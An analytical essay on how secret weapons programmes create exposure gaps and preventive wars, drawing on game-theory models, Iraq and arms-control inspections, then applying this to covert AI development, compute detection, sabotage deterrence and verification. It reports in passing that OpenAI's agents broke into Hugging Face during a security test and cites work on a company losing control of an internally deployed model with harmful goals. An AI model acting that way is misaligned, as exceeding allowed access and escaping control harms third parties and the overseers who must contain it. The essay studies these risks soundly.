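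Detecting the reactor was slow, but the response was quick because Israel already had the aircraft and bombs it needed. Secrecy about the reactor's purpose also meant that it lacked strong air defences, which made it easier to destroy.

### Ukrainian drones near Russian airfields

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine used small drones to attack several Russian air bases, one of them more than 4,000 km from Ukraine. Its security service had smuggled the drones into Russia and hidden them under the roofs of wooden cabins, which trucks then carried close to the bases. The roofs opened by remote control and the drones flew out. Ukraine said the operation used 117 drones and took about 18 months to prepare.

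Russian troops had been facing similar drones at the front for years, so Russia could develop countermeasures. Ukraine hid only the drones' position and the plan, which kept Russia from going on alert. Russia learned of both when the first drones took off, minutes before they reached bombers parked in the open.

Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft. American officials estimated that it hit about 20 and destroyed about 10 of them. Russia moved some of its surviving bombers to more distant bases within days, but it no longer makes the main types it lost. Because Ukraine could choose when to attack, the few days Russia took to respond were enough for Ukraine to do damage that will last for years.

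Ukraine also used up much of its advantage in doing so, since Russian guards now know to look inside trucks. This fits Long's claim that a state at war has little reason to save a clandestine capability once using it could change the outcome. These drones could not do decisive damage within the exposure gap, and the war went on, but a weapon that could would make the gap far more dangerous.

### What secrecy costs the attacker

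Secrecy makes a weapon more expensive to develop, because the programme has to pay for background checks, separate computer networks and remote test sites. Secrecy may also lead to a worse weapon, or one that its owner doesn't know how to use. In the 1860s France developed an early machine gun, the mitrailleuse, in such secrecy that its army had little chance to work out how to fight with it. According to Mahnken, the gun made little difference in the war against Prussia in 1870. Holmes adds that a weapon may not work at all if its users have never practised with it in realistic conditions.

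Secrecy also makes it harder for a government to plan. The United States restricts its most sensitive projects to small groups of people, and officials with access to one project often have no access to others. Green and Long report that even in classified war games, many players have to trust that a capability exists without learning what it does. One organiser called such capabilities "magic pixie dust". A commander who knows only that a capability exists cannot build a plan around it.

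Governments limit how many people know about a secret project because each extra person might reveal it. Suppose each person on a project has a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of revealing it, independently of the others. With 1,000 people, the chance of a leak is 63 per cent in the first year and over 99 per cent within six years. With 50 people, it is 5 per cent in the first year and 26 per cent within six years. But 50 people would probably work more slowly. If they needed 20 years, the chance of a leak before they finished would also be 63 per cent, and the target would have had 20 years to improve its own technology.

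Real leaks are less regular than this. Biopreparat kept tens of thousands of people quiet for about fifteen years, partly because many of them knew only their own part of the work and the state punished disclosure severely. By contrast, a handful of spies gave away the American submarine secret. Hiding the physical signs of a programme has probably become harder since then. Mahnken points out that governments must now worry about commercial satellites and amateur observers as well as foreign intelligence services, and that almost anyone near a test site can take a picture with a phone.

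## How suspicion of hidden weapons leads to preventive attack

Israel bombed the Syrian reactor only after obtaining photographs from inside the building. A government without such proof may still suspect that a rival is secretly building a weapon. If it waits until it is certain, it may face a finished weapon and an exposure gap, but if it attacks at once, it may find that there was nothing to destroy. In a preventive attack, a state strikes now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later.

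### The commitment problem

Preventive attacks can happen even when nobody hides anything. Suppose two states share an income of 100 a year from a disputed region. In a war the winner would take all of it, but the fighting would do lasting damage that costs each side 10 a year. The stronger state would have an 80 per cent chance of winning today, but next year its rival will finish a weapon that makes the odds even.

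If the stronger state attacks now, it can expect 80 − 10 = 70 a year, or 700 over ten years. If it waits, it can demand at most the whole 100 this year. From next year, the rival could expect 50 − 10 = 40 a year from fighting and will not accept less, so the stronger state can keep at most 60. Waiting therefore yields at most 100 + 9 × 60 = 640 over ten years, so the stronger state attacks.

Both states would do better if they split the income 75 to 25 for all ten years. The stronger state would get 750, and its rival would get 250 instead of the 100 it can expect from a war today. But the rival would have to promise not to ask for more once it had the weapon, and nobody could make it keep that promise. A state that will soon be stronger cannot credibly promise restraint, which is known as the commitment problem.

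### When a state can choose whether to arm

Scholars often apply this argument to shifts in power that come from economic growth. Debs and Monteiro (2014) point out in *Known Unknowns* that most large and rapid shifts come instead from decisions to arm, and a state can decide not to arm if it expects arming to provoke an attack.

Their model has two players, a state that might build a weapon and a rival that wants to stop it. The game has two periods, and in each the players divide a benefit such as territory. It goes as follows:

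1. The state decides whether to invest in the weapon, at a cost of k. The rival does not see this decision.
2. If the state has invested, the rival detects it with probability p. The rival never gets a false alarm.
3. The rival either attacks, which stops the weapon, or offers the state a share of the benefit.
4. If the rival did not attack, the weapon is ready in the second period and the state can demand a larger share.

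Let G be what that larger share is worth to the state when it decides whether to invest. The weapon is not worth its cost if

G ≤ k

and the state then has no reason to build it. Let W be the value that a war would destroy. If G ≤ W, the rival would rather live with the weapon than fight, so there is peace even if the state builds. War is possible only when G is larger than both k and W.

Even then, peace holds if the rival can see every investment. It would attack any state that built the weapon, so no state builds it. Debs and Monteiro show that less than perfect detection is enough, provided that

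(1 − p)G ≤ k

The left-hand side is the builder's expected gain after allowing for the chance of detection. If a weapon costs a tenth of the gain it brings, the rival has to detect at least 90 per cent of attempts to build one.

When detection is worse than this, no simple pattern of behaviour can last. If the state never built, the rival would have no reason to attack, so building would be safe. If the state always built, the rival would always attack, so building would be a waste. In equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its own behaviour, both are unpredictable. The state builds with probability

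q = 1 ÷ (p + (1 − p)G/W)

and the rival sometimes attacks without having detected anything. Some of these attacks hit a state that is building nothing. Debs and Monteiro call such wars "mistaken" and not "accidental", because the rival starts them deliberately.

### An illustration

The political scientist William Spaniel reduces the argument to a game in which each side makes one choice and the rival cannot see whether the other state is building weapons. The numbers below are invented for illustration. Each cell gives the result for the state that might build, then for its rival.

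| | Rival attacks | Rival does not attack |
|---|---|---|
| **State builds** | −10, −3 | +1, −10 |
| **State does not build** | −6, −3 | 0, 0 |

If building is visible, the rival attacks only if the state builds, because it would lose 3 by attacking a builder and 10 by not attacking. The state would lose 10 by building, so it does not build, and the rival does not attack.

If the rival cannot see whether the state has built a weapon, it compares the 3 it loses by attacking with the 10 it loses by not attacking if the weapon exists. The expected losses are equal when the state builds with probability 0.3, which matches Debs and Monteiro's formula for p = 0, W = 3 and G = 10. If the rival attacks with probability a, the state's expected payoff is (1 − a) − 10a from building and −6a from not building. These are equal when a is 0.2.

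The rival cannot tell whether a state is building a weapon, so 70 per cent of its attacks hit a state that was not building one. Out of 100 pairs of states in this position, 56 would have neither a weapon nor a war, and in 24 the state would finish its weapon. The rival would attack in the other 20, hitting a state that was building a weapon in 6 cases and one that was not in 14. Real governments do not choose at random, but the probabilities can also represent each side's uncertainty about the other.

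If attacking lowers the rival's payoff by only 1, the state builds with probability 0.1. The rival still attacks with probability 0.2, because that probability depends only on what the state stands to gain and lose. The rival's small loss from attacking deters the state from building in most cases, so 90 per cent of attacks hit a state that was not building.

Debs and Monteiro find a similar result in a longer version of their model, where an attack stops the target from building weapons for a set number of periods. The more periods the effect lasts, the larger the share of attacks that hit states that were not building weapons. An attacker that loses 3 to gain three periods of safety loses 1 per period, so making the effect last longer works like reducing the attacker's losses.

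Better intelligence has the opposite effect. Suppose the loss from an attack is again 3 and the rival has a 5 per cent chance of detecting a builder. The overall probability of an attack falls from 20 to about 12 per cent, and the share of attacks that are mistaken falls from 70 to 61 per cent. Once the rival can detect one builder in eleven, building is no longer worthwhile and the attacks stop.

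Secrecy hurts both the state that might build weapons and its rival. When building is hidden, the state loses 1.2 on average and the rival loses 3, but neither would lose anything if building were visible. A state that is not building should therefore want to prove it, yet in the best-known case the state often refused to.

### Iraq in 2003

In March 2003 the United States led an invasion of Iraq. According to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019), the main purpose was to end Iraq's pursuit of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Investigators later found that Iraq had no such weapons and had suspended its programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once other countries lifted their sanctions.

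Debs and Monteiro illustrate their theory with the 2003 Iraq War. Before the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq had come very close to building a nuclear weapon while hiding its progress. Afterwards it concealed most of its biological programme for years, until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel. Given this record, a lack of evidence did not reassure American intelligence agencies. Coe and Vaynman report that the agencies relied almost entirely on presumption when they concluded in 2002 that Iraq was still pursuing these weapons.

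In the model's terms, p was low and G was high. W also seemed low, because American leaders expected to win quickly. *What Caused the Iraq War?* (Debs and Monteiro, 2013) adds that American military dominance and the attacks of 11 September 2001 together made a preventive war more likely.

There are several explanations for why Saddam obstructed inspectors when he had little to hide. Coe and Vaynman think he feared that the United States would use what the inspectors learned to help overthrow him. He had some grounds for this fear, since American newspapers reported in early 1999 that US intelligence had used the United Nations inspections to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications. Spaniel mentions another motive, that Saddam wanted Iran to think he might still have the weapons.

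Neither motive explains why Saddam accepted the risk of a war he was bound to lose. Schram (2020) suggests in *When Deterrence Fails* that he expected a much milder response. When Iraq turned inspectors away in 1998, the United States bombed Iraqi weapons facilities for four days and then stopped. If Saddam thought the likely penalty was more bombing, defiance looked fairly safe. Schram concludes that being good at limited strikes can make a state less able to deter, because its opponent no longer expects a full war.

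Spaniel doubts that poor information caused the invasion. By mid-February 2003, 100,000 American troops were in Kuwait, and Saddam could see that the threat was real. He then began cooperating with the inspectors. Hans Blix, who led the inspections, later wrote that the Iraqis had become "almost frantic" in handing over material and finding people for him to interview. Spaniel argues that if the United States had gone to war because it lacked information, it would have tried to negotiate at this point.

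Debs and Monteiro replied that Blix wrote this in a memoir after the war, and that his reports to the United Nations had been ambiguous until the invasion. They also argued that the United States could have had reason to attack even if it had known Iraq had no programme in March 2003, because it doubted it would detect a new one in time.

Their reply shows that the United States lacked complete information, but not that it went to war for this reason. If doubts about what Iraq might do years later were enough to cause the war, no inspection that spring could have prevented it. The theory would then fit almost any attack on a much weaker enemy, which would make it hard to test.

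The Duck of Minerva, the international relations blog that hosted this debate, also published the objection that a rational model can predict a preventive war without correctly explaining it. The political scientist David Lake prefers explanations that allow for errors of judgement. American leaders, for example, expected the war to cost little, but it lasted for years. The model takes the expected cost as given, so it cannot explain why they underestimated it so badly.

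### Why inspection can be dangerous

Coe and Vaynman argue that hidden arming cannot fully explain any preventive war, because a state can usually make its arming visible by letting inspectors in. Suppose inspections were perfect and revealed nothing except arming. A state that cheated on an agreement would then be no better off than one that had armed without an agreement, because its rival would know at once in either case. Until one side cheated, both would benefit from not having to arm or fight. They could therefore always reach a deal, however tempting the weapon.

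In practice, to check that a military base contains no banned weapons, inspectors have to go inside, where they may also learn how to attack it. Inspection therefore has to meet two requirements, which Coe and Vaynman call transparency and security. Transparency requires that inspection be likely enough to catch cheating to deter it. Security requires that inspection not reveal so much that the inspecting state would rather use the information to attack than keep the agreement.

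Suppose, in the same illustration, that every 10 percentage points of detection also reveal targets that add 2 to the value of an attack for the rival. The rival loses 3 by attacking, so once detection exceeds 15 per cent, it gains overall by attacking even a state that is building nothing. The state needs a detection rate of at least one in eleven, or about 9 per cent, to convince the rival that it would not dare to build. The rival therefore has no reason to attack when detection is between 9 and 15 per cent.

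Now suppose the weapon is worth 10 to its builder instead of 1. Detection would then have to reach 50 per cent to deter building, but the rival would attack once it reached 15 per cent. No level of inspection can both reassure the rival and keep the inspected state safe from attack, so there is no deal.

This changes Debs and Monteiro's conclusion. Hidden arming leads to war only if the inspecting state cannot credibly promise not to exploit what it learns. The commitment problem therefore affects both sides, since the weaker state may use a future weapon and the stronger one may attack the sites that inspections reveal, and neither can credibly promise otherwise.

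The severity of the trade-off depends on the weapon and the country. To verify a ban on making nuclear material, inspectors would need to visit only a few large plants, but to verify a ban on turning that material into a bomb, they could need to visit many military bases. Inspectors learn little new in a country where civilian companies own the sites and a free press already reports on the armed forces. But if the army runs the sites and also protects the government from its own people, inspectors may learn how to bring the government down.

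Coe and Vaynman looked for this pattern in two other periods. Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships, which spies could count without inspections. A similar agreement on armies and air forces would have required inspections, and the powers never reached one. Britain opposed inspections for fear of revealing its military weaknesses, while France would not trust Germany without them. During the Cold War, most agreements covered weapons that each superpower could monitor by itself. The superpowers agreed to inspections only in the rare cases where both thought inspectors would learn little beyond what they were sent to check.

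By their estimate, the arms races in Iraq and these two periods account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. That figure is the total spent in those races, not the amount the countries would have saved if inspection had been safe.

Better monitoring technology may not help. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues that tools such as small satellites and AI can make it easier to check an agreement, but the same information can give the side that collects it a military advantage. Politics may matter as much as technology. Uncertainty after a change of leader or social unrest can make adversaries more willing to agree, according to *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), New Books Network's summary of a book by Vaynman.

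### When a rival can hide only its progress

Iraq's enemies did not know whether it had a programme. Often a government knows that its rival is working on a weapon and is unsure only about how close it is. Bas and Coe (2012), in *Arms Diffusion and War*, study this situation. One state already has a new weapon, and its rival has a chance λ of getting it in the next period. If the whole disputed income counts as 1, the state that has the weapon attacks when

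w + δλ(w − v)/(1 − δ) > 1

Here w is the yearly share it can expect from fighting now, after the costs of war, and v is the largest share it can keep once both have the weapon. The factor δ is how much next year's income is worth compared with this year's.

In the example with an income of 100, w was 0.7, v was 0.6, and the rival was certain to get the weapon the next year. If δ is 0.9, the formula gives a threshold probability of one in three. A state that thinks its rival is less likely than that to get the weapon in the coming year does better to postpone the cost of a war and keep watching.

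The builder therefore has a reason to hide its progress. If its enemy can follow the work, the enemy can wait until the weapon is almost ready and then attack. But if the enemy knows only that the weapon will be finished within ten years, with each year equally likely, it has much less to go on. The chance that a still unfinished weapon will be completed in the coming year starts at one in ten and does not exceed one in three until eight years have passed. By then the builder has had an 80 per cent chance of finishing.

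Secrecy about a programme's progress can therefore prevent a war, even though uncertainty over whether a programme exists can cause one. Bas and Coe's result holds only if there is no enforceable agreement to stop the work. Without such an agreement, if inspections revealed rapid progress, the enemy would only learn when to attack.

Bas and Coe apply the model to the American nuclear monopoly. In June 1946 President Truman wrote himself a note about dropping an atomic bomb on Stalin. He knew that the Soviet Union was working on its own bomb, yet he did nothing to stop it, and the Soviet Union tested one in 1949. Bas and Coe think he did not act partly because his government expected the work to take much longer. Other explanations are that the United States was not ready for another war or had moral objections to starting one, and these could all be partly true.

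Bas and Coe also discuss the Musket Wars in New Zealand in the early nineteenth century. European traders sold firearms to some Maori tribes before others, and the tribes that had them tried to destroy or enslave those that did not. Bas and Coe see these attacks as preventive, because every visiting ship might arm another tribe. The tribes also fought for revenge and captives, so the timing of the attacks fits the model but does not prove that prevention was the motive.

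A war can start before either side has the weapon. If each side expects that whoever gets it first will attack to stop the other from getting it too, the side with the worse prospects may prefer to fight at once. Bas and Coe argue that Israel's nuclear programme, which Egypt knew about, contributed in this way to the Six-Day War of 1967. They acknowledge that the historical work behind this view is controversial.

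### What verification would have to reveal

The peaceful case holds only if a rival learns that a state is building a weapon early enough to respond. Debs and Monteiro build this timing into their model, where the rival always has the chance to attack between the investment and the finished weapon. But detection a week before completion would not help a government that needs a month to prepare.

The more a builder stands to lose if its rival catches it, the less reliable detection has to be to deter it. In the illustration, a builder that is attacked loses ten times what the weapon would bring, so a one in eleven chance of detection is enough. In Debs and Monteiro's model, it loses only its investment, because it was getting no more from peace than it could expect from war. If that investment is a tenth of what the weapon would bring, deterrence requires 90 per cent detection. Saddam lost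 his government and his life, which is closer to the illustration, but deterrence depends on the loss a leader expects. If he expects a limited strike, in which he would lose only three times what the weapon would bring, the detection rate in the illustration has to rise to one in four.

Inspections can also help without detecting anything. Spaniel points out that inspectors close off the easiest places to build, which makes the weapon more expensive. If the cost rose from 10 to 40 per cent of the weapon's value to the state, Debs and Monteiro's condition would require only a 60 per cent chance of detection. The rival could also buy the state off for less, since it would only need to offer the weapon's value minus its cost.

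Detecting violations deters them only if the rival then acts. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, complains that Washington is usually reluctant to respond to violations because it wants to protect the agreement. If a government acts on only one detected violation in five, the detection rate needed to deter cheating in the illustration is five times as high, at 45 per cent.

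False alarms are a harder problem, and neither Debs and Monteiro nor Coe and Vaynman include them. If nobody is building weapons, every alarm is false, so a rational rival would ignore them all. But if the rival ignores alarms, a state can build weapons safely. Inspectors therefore need a way to check whether an alarm is real, which usually means going further into the places the state most wants to protect.

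The reassurance also has to last, because a clean inspection shows only that a state is not building weapons now. In 2003, the American government was also worried about what Iraq might build in later years. Monitoring has to continue for as long as a state could restart its programme, and it has to be closer if the state already has the expertise to finish quickly. Coe and Vaynman expect warships to be easier to limit than cyber weapons of similar importance, because a warship is large and looks unlike anything civilian. Inspectors looking for a cyber weapon might have to read everything on a country's computers, including its other secrets.

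## How hidden AI development could outrun a response

Working out how far a rival's AI project has progressed is difficult in much the same way as inspecting for a cyber weapon. An outsider can see a data centre but can't tell whether its chips are answering customers' questions or training a more powerful model. The other signs of hidden work depend on who is hiding it. A company may keep its strongest model for its own use, a state may run a covert AI project, and a government or a small group may secretly use AI to design a weapon.

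| What outsiders might see | A company keeps its best model internal | A state runs a covert AI project | Someone designs a weapon with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and power | The data centres, but not what they are running | Large sites; small, scattered ones are easier to hide | Very little, if the designers use an existing model |
| Staff | Known employees, who may resign or leak | Specialists who drop out of sight | Perhaps a handful of people |
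| Publications | Whatever the company chooses to publish | A sudden silence | None |
| Products | None until release | None | Tests and factories, if the weapon needs them |

When scientists stop publishing on a subject, their silence can be a clue to secret weapons work. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb. AI companies already keep many of their methods secret for commercial reasons, so a government would learn less from their silence.

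### Models that stay inside a company

AI companies usually use a new model themselves before they sell it. In 2025 Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, published *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report on the risks of this internal deployment. It discusses two main scenarios. In one, a company uses a model with harmful goals for its own AI research and loses control of the model. In the other, a company gains enormous power before anyone outside notices.

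A company can benefit from an AI model without having any customers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that if a developer used a forbidden model only inside one organisation, for instance to do AI research, the wider effects on society could come later. Until then, outsiders would lack one of the most obvious signs that the model exists.

OpenAI gave the public an unusual look at an unreleased model on 6 October 2026, when it published 722 mathematics manuscripts the model had written. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, so mathematicians could verify those results without access to the model. OpenAI warned that the other results could contain errors.

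The manuscripts are good evidence that a company can have a model well ahead of anything it sells, at least in mathematics. They are weaker evidence about weapons development, which usually requires experiments as well as reasoning. Because they are a collection of successes, they also don't show how often the model failed. Outsiders learned of this ability only because OpenAI chose to publish, which a company trying to hide its lead would not do.

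Outside testers often see a model only shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because some of the worst risks may arise while the company uses the model internally. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test. Apollo says that tests of a finished model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo had an interest in this conclusion because it was preparing to work as an evaluator inside AI companies, but a test just before release cannot prevent an accident that happens months earlier.

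### Covert state projects

A state may want to hide the data centre as well as the model. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates how large a data centre could be before other states noticed it. It measures size in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one H100, a chip Nvidia launched in 2022. The paper rates detection of an undisguised site as mostly workable at 10,000 H100-equivalents but not at 100. An actively concealed site might escape detection even at 100,000, though hiding one that large would be difficult.

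Analysts can use records of chip ownership to set a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. They can trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips produced to the company that owns them, and could probably trace much of the rest. *How to Catch a GPU* infers that about a million are unaccounted for, so the largest hidden cluster could not have many more chips than that.

But the owner of a chip is not always its user. Chinese companies have rented computing power in other countries, a practice the United States moved to restrict in November 2026. Smuggling also makes the records less reliable. According to Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs*, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a congressional hearing that he believed people were smuggling computers containing his company's chips.

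A million chips would be hard to power in one place. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts. A million would need 1,300 megawatts, more than most nuclear power reactors produce. A state might power 100,000 without using the public grid, since the reactors on some aircraft carriers can generate that much electricity. Chips also become about 1.6 times as energy-efficient each year. If this continues for five years, matching the computing power of 100,000 H100s will take only about 12 megawatts.

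Better training methods make hiding even easier. If the computing needed to train a given model halves every nine months, as in the earlier example of leaders and followers, a project that needs 100,000 chips today will need only 10,000 in two and a half years. *How to Catch a GPU* rates an actively concealed site of that size as much harder to find. A state could also divide the training among many small sites, which *Verifying International Agreements on AI* considers a growing challenge for inspectors.

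People may reveal a covert AI project even if its buildings go unnoticed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends using spies, leaks, whistleblowers and interviews, and estimates that governments could start doing so within a year. These methods could give less warning if AI does more of the research and projects employ fewer people.

All of these figures are judgements about hypothetical projects, not records of how often searches succeed. *How to Catch a GPU* acknowledges that the true limit depends on what intelligence agencies can do by combining their methods, which is hard to estimate from public information.

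### Weapons designed with AI

Someone who can use an existing model may be able to design a weapon without a data centre. Detection then depends on the steps that follow design. A nuclear weapon still needs uranium or plutonium, and a new missile needs factories and test flights. A cyber weapon needs no such materials, factories or test flights, so the attack itself may be the first visible sign of it.

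Allison and Herzog treat even superintelligent AI as a tool for human designers in their model of nuclear programmes. They calculate the probability of detection from the difference between the ability to hide and the ability to detect, and assume that it is 50 per cent when the two abilities are equal. This figure is a convenient starting point, not an estimate of how often inspectors would find a weapon designed with AI.

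### Why speed matters

AI can create an exposure gap even if it speeds up work on weapons and countermeasures equally.

In the earlier example of a six-year weapon and a four-year countermeasure, a target that detects the programme after two years is ready just in time. If AI halves both development times, the weapon is ready after three years. The target still needs two years to notice it and now needs two more to respond, so its countermeasure arrives after four years, a year too late. Larger speed-ups make the gap longer:

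| Speed-up on both sides | Weapon ready after | Target detects it after | Countermeasure ready after | Exposure gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 years | 2 years | 6 years | None |
| 2 times | 3 years | 2 years | 4 years | 1 year |
| 4 times | 1.5 years | 2 years | 3 years | 1.5 years |
| 10 times | 0.6 years | 2 years | 2.4 years | 1.8 years |

The gap grows because detection does not get faster. With a very large speed-up, the gap approaches two years, the whole time the target takes to notice the programme.

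If the attacker's work becomes twice as fast, the target can still respond in time, but only by making its own work four times as fast, so that it finishes the countermeasure within one year. If the attacker's work becomes four times as fast, the attacker finishes before the target notices anything, and no increase in response speed is enough.

Earlier detection would also give the target enough time to respond. If AI halved detection time along with everything else, the target would notice the programme after one year and have its countermeasure ready after three, just in time. AI might help analysts search satellite images and financial records this quickly, but they also need access to the evidence, and a government still has to decide how to respond.

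The other remedy is to prepare before there is any sign of a weapon. If the speed-up is twofold, the target closes the gap if it has already done half the work on the countermeasure. A defence already in place that works against many weapons, such as respirators or offline copies of important data, can close the gap however large the speed-up is.

AI may also speed up some stages more than others. Suppose design and construction each take two of the countermeasure's original four years, and AI halves only the design time. The countermeasure then takes three years instead of two, and the gap in the twofold case grows from one year to two. An attacker that has to build factories faces the same limit. The most dangerous combination is therefore a weapon that is mostly software and a defence that is mostly equipment. If the defence is also software and updates itself, faster development could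 help the defender a great deal.

### How much AI has sped up AI research

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. Humans still supervise this work. Anthropic also found no sustained doubling in the pace of its progress.

These two findings are consistent. If the 26 per cent is a share of research time, and Claude does its part instantly while everything else takes as long as before, the research would take 74 per cent of its former time, making it about 1.35 times as fast. On the same assumptions, AI would have to do half of the work to double the pace and nine-tenths of it to increase the pace tenfold.

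The real effect could be larger, because AI also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, because people have to check what it produces. The figures cover only Anthropic, which used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude was leading. They are evidence against a large speed-up at Anthropic by that summer, but weak evidence about a project that publishes no figures. They are also weak evidence about 2027, because the share of work Claude led had risen from almost nothing in six months.

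### Deterring a bid for dominance by sabotage

Governments that cannot count on having a countermeasure in time may try to stop the weapon instead. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that rival states can already use the threat of sabotage to deter one another from AI projects aimed at world domination. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang has since become chief AI officer at Meta, which is developing advanced AI models.

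Hendrycks and colleagues are concerned with superintelligence, meaning AI that is vastly better than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. A state that builds and controls one will have its rivals at its mercy, and a state that loses control of one will endanger everyone. Rivals therefore have reason to disable the project whichever outcome they expect, and if every state understands this, none will try to build one. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction.

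A state would begin with the mildest measures and escalate if they failed:

1. Spy on the developer's messages, staff and buildings.
2. Secretly damage the project, for example by corrupting the training data or making chips fail more often.
3. Openly attack data centres or their power stations with cyber weapons.
4. Bomb them.
5. Threaten things that have nothing to do with AI, or widen the conflict.

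Hendrycks and colleagues think that a developer could not prevent sabotage. Missiles can reach any data centre above ground, and building one underground would take three to five times as long and could bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Training a model is also unpredictable even when nobody interferes, so engineers may not realise that poor results are due to sabotage.

MAIM depends on timely detection in a way that nuclear deterrence does not. A state with missile submarines can wait until an enemy has attacked and then retaliate. But a state has to sabotage a rival's AI project before the project succeeds, because the state may be unable to respond afterwards.

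Suppose a project needs another ten years of research at today's pace to overpower its rivals. Hendrycks and colleagues give an example in which thousands of AI researchers speed up progress tenfold, which would reduce ten years to one. A rival that took eight months to notice the project and three more to decide and act would respond with a month to spare. If the speed-up were twentyfold, the project would finish in six months, two months before the rival noticed it.

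A project is harder to deter when the builder stands to gain more from it. In Debs and Monteiro's model, a builder that gets caught loses only its investment, so a project that would bring in 100 times what it costs is worth trying unless rivals can stop at least 99 attempts in 100. Global dominance might be worth far more than 100 times the investment. Rivals with less reliable detection could still deter the builder if they also threatened something else it valued, but this would increase the risk of a wider war.

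Critics have focused on this dependence on detection. In 2025, the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* that states may not be able to see how close a rival is to superintelligence. Chips and data centres are an uncertain guide, since a new method could let a project get much further with the same equipment. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt to superintelligence, argued the same year in *Refining MAIM* that states would need to act well before AI took over AI research, because after that they might have too little time to respond.

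Hendrycks and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They point out that the threat of sabotage gives states leverage to demand inspections, so states don't have to rely on spies alone. They also think most AI companies are easy to spy on, because an unknown flaw in the staff's phones or messaging software would be enough to get in. In a later reply to critics, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja argued that deterrence can work despite some uncertainty and is better than the alternatives.

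The reply about spying is persuasive for a large company with thousands of employees, but less so for a small military project that uses no ordinary phones or commercial software. Inspections help only if the suspected state agrees to them and the inspectors know which sites to visit.

Even timely sabotage may only delay a project. Stuxnet, which Hendrycks and colleagues use as a comparison, damaged roughly 1,000 of Iran's centrifuges, and Iran soon replaced them. Rivals might have to sabotage a determined AI developer repeatedly to stop it, and its engineers would learn something from each attack about how to prevent the next.

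Sabotage also has little downside for the attacker. In the earlier illustration of preventive attack, a larger share of attacks were mistaken when attacking had a smaller downside. A cyberattack on the wrong data centre would do much less harm than the invasion of Iraq, but the victim might not know that it was a mistake or that the attacker meant to stop there. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise this danger and want states to agree in advance which projects are unacceptable and what each level of escalation means. They also recommend building data centres far from cities.

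MAIM is most plausible if superintelligence requires years of work at enormous, conspicuous sites. A target would need protection most if a few people could develop it quickly with hidden computers, but MAIM is least plausible in that case.

### Whether a lead could be decisive

The argument for sabotage assumes that the leading state could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one actor to overpower all others. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish this from an advantage that lets a state subdue rivals but leaves nuclear deterrence intact, such as a cyber weapon that could suddenly destroy a country's infrastructure. To overpower another nuclear state, the leading state would have to stop it from retaliating. They suggest that AI might make this possible by locating submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by producing a working missile shield.

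To disarm a nuclear rival, the leader would have to stop almost every warhead. If the rival has 200 warheads and the leader can destroy or intercept 95 per cent of them, ten will still get through. The leader could test parts of its plan beforehand but could not rehearse the whole attack, so it would have to trust its estimate of how many warheads it could stop.

The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons from July 1945 to August 1949, but it did not come close to controlling the world. The Soviet Union tightened its hold on Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin in 1948. It could do so partly because the United States had very few bombs, about nine in mid-1946 and about 50 two years later. Using them would have killed enormous numbers of people without stopping the Soviet army from advancing into Western Europe. American leaders also had moral and political reasons for restraint,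 so the outcome does not show how much they could have achieved by being more ruthless.

In July 1949 the CIA still thought the Soviet Union would most likely have its first atomic bomb in mid-1953, but the Soviets tested one the following month, ending the American monopoly. Spies inside the American project had helped Soviet scientists catch up. A state leading in AI could likewise lose much of its lead if someone stole its model, since copying software is far easier than building a bomb from stolen plans.

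A lead in AI could be more powerful than the US nuclear monopoly was, because AI might speed up every kind of military research. If a state's research ran ten times faster, a six-month lead would be worth five years of progress at today's pace. But to overpower its rivals, the state would also have to turn the research into working weapons within those six months. The United States had a working bomb in 1945 but needed years to build a large arsenal.

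Hendrycks and colleagues compare a state with sole possession of superintelligence to the Spanish conquerors of the Aztecs. The Spanish had the advantage of steel and horses, but they also had tens of thousands of local allies, and smallpox killed much of the Aztec population. A modern state with a lead in AI might also find allies, or persuade its rivals to surrender without a fight. The case for a decisive advantage is strongest for weapons that a state can copy as easily as software, and weakest for those it must manufacture in large numbers.

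### How verification might work

An agreement to restrict AI could reduce the need for sabotage, but each side would have to check that the other was keeping it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to do this. Some are for finding covert projects, while others monitor organisations that do high-risk research, check how known chips are used, or slow the spread of dangerous technology. The paper ranks these methods informally, based on judgements of their likely costs and benefits.

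*Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends combining several layers of verification. For example, infrared satellite images can reveal a suspicious building, which inspectors can visit to look for hidden rooms. Suppliers' records may show orders for equipment, and cameras inside known data centres can show whether anyone removes or tampers with the chips. A state that cheats would have to evade all of these methods, though the approach still depends on the state letting inspectors in.

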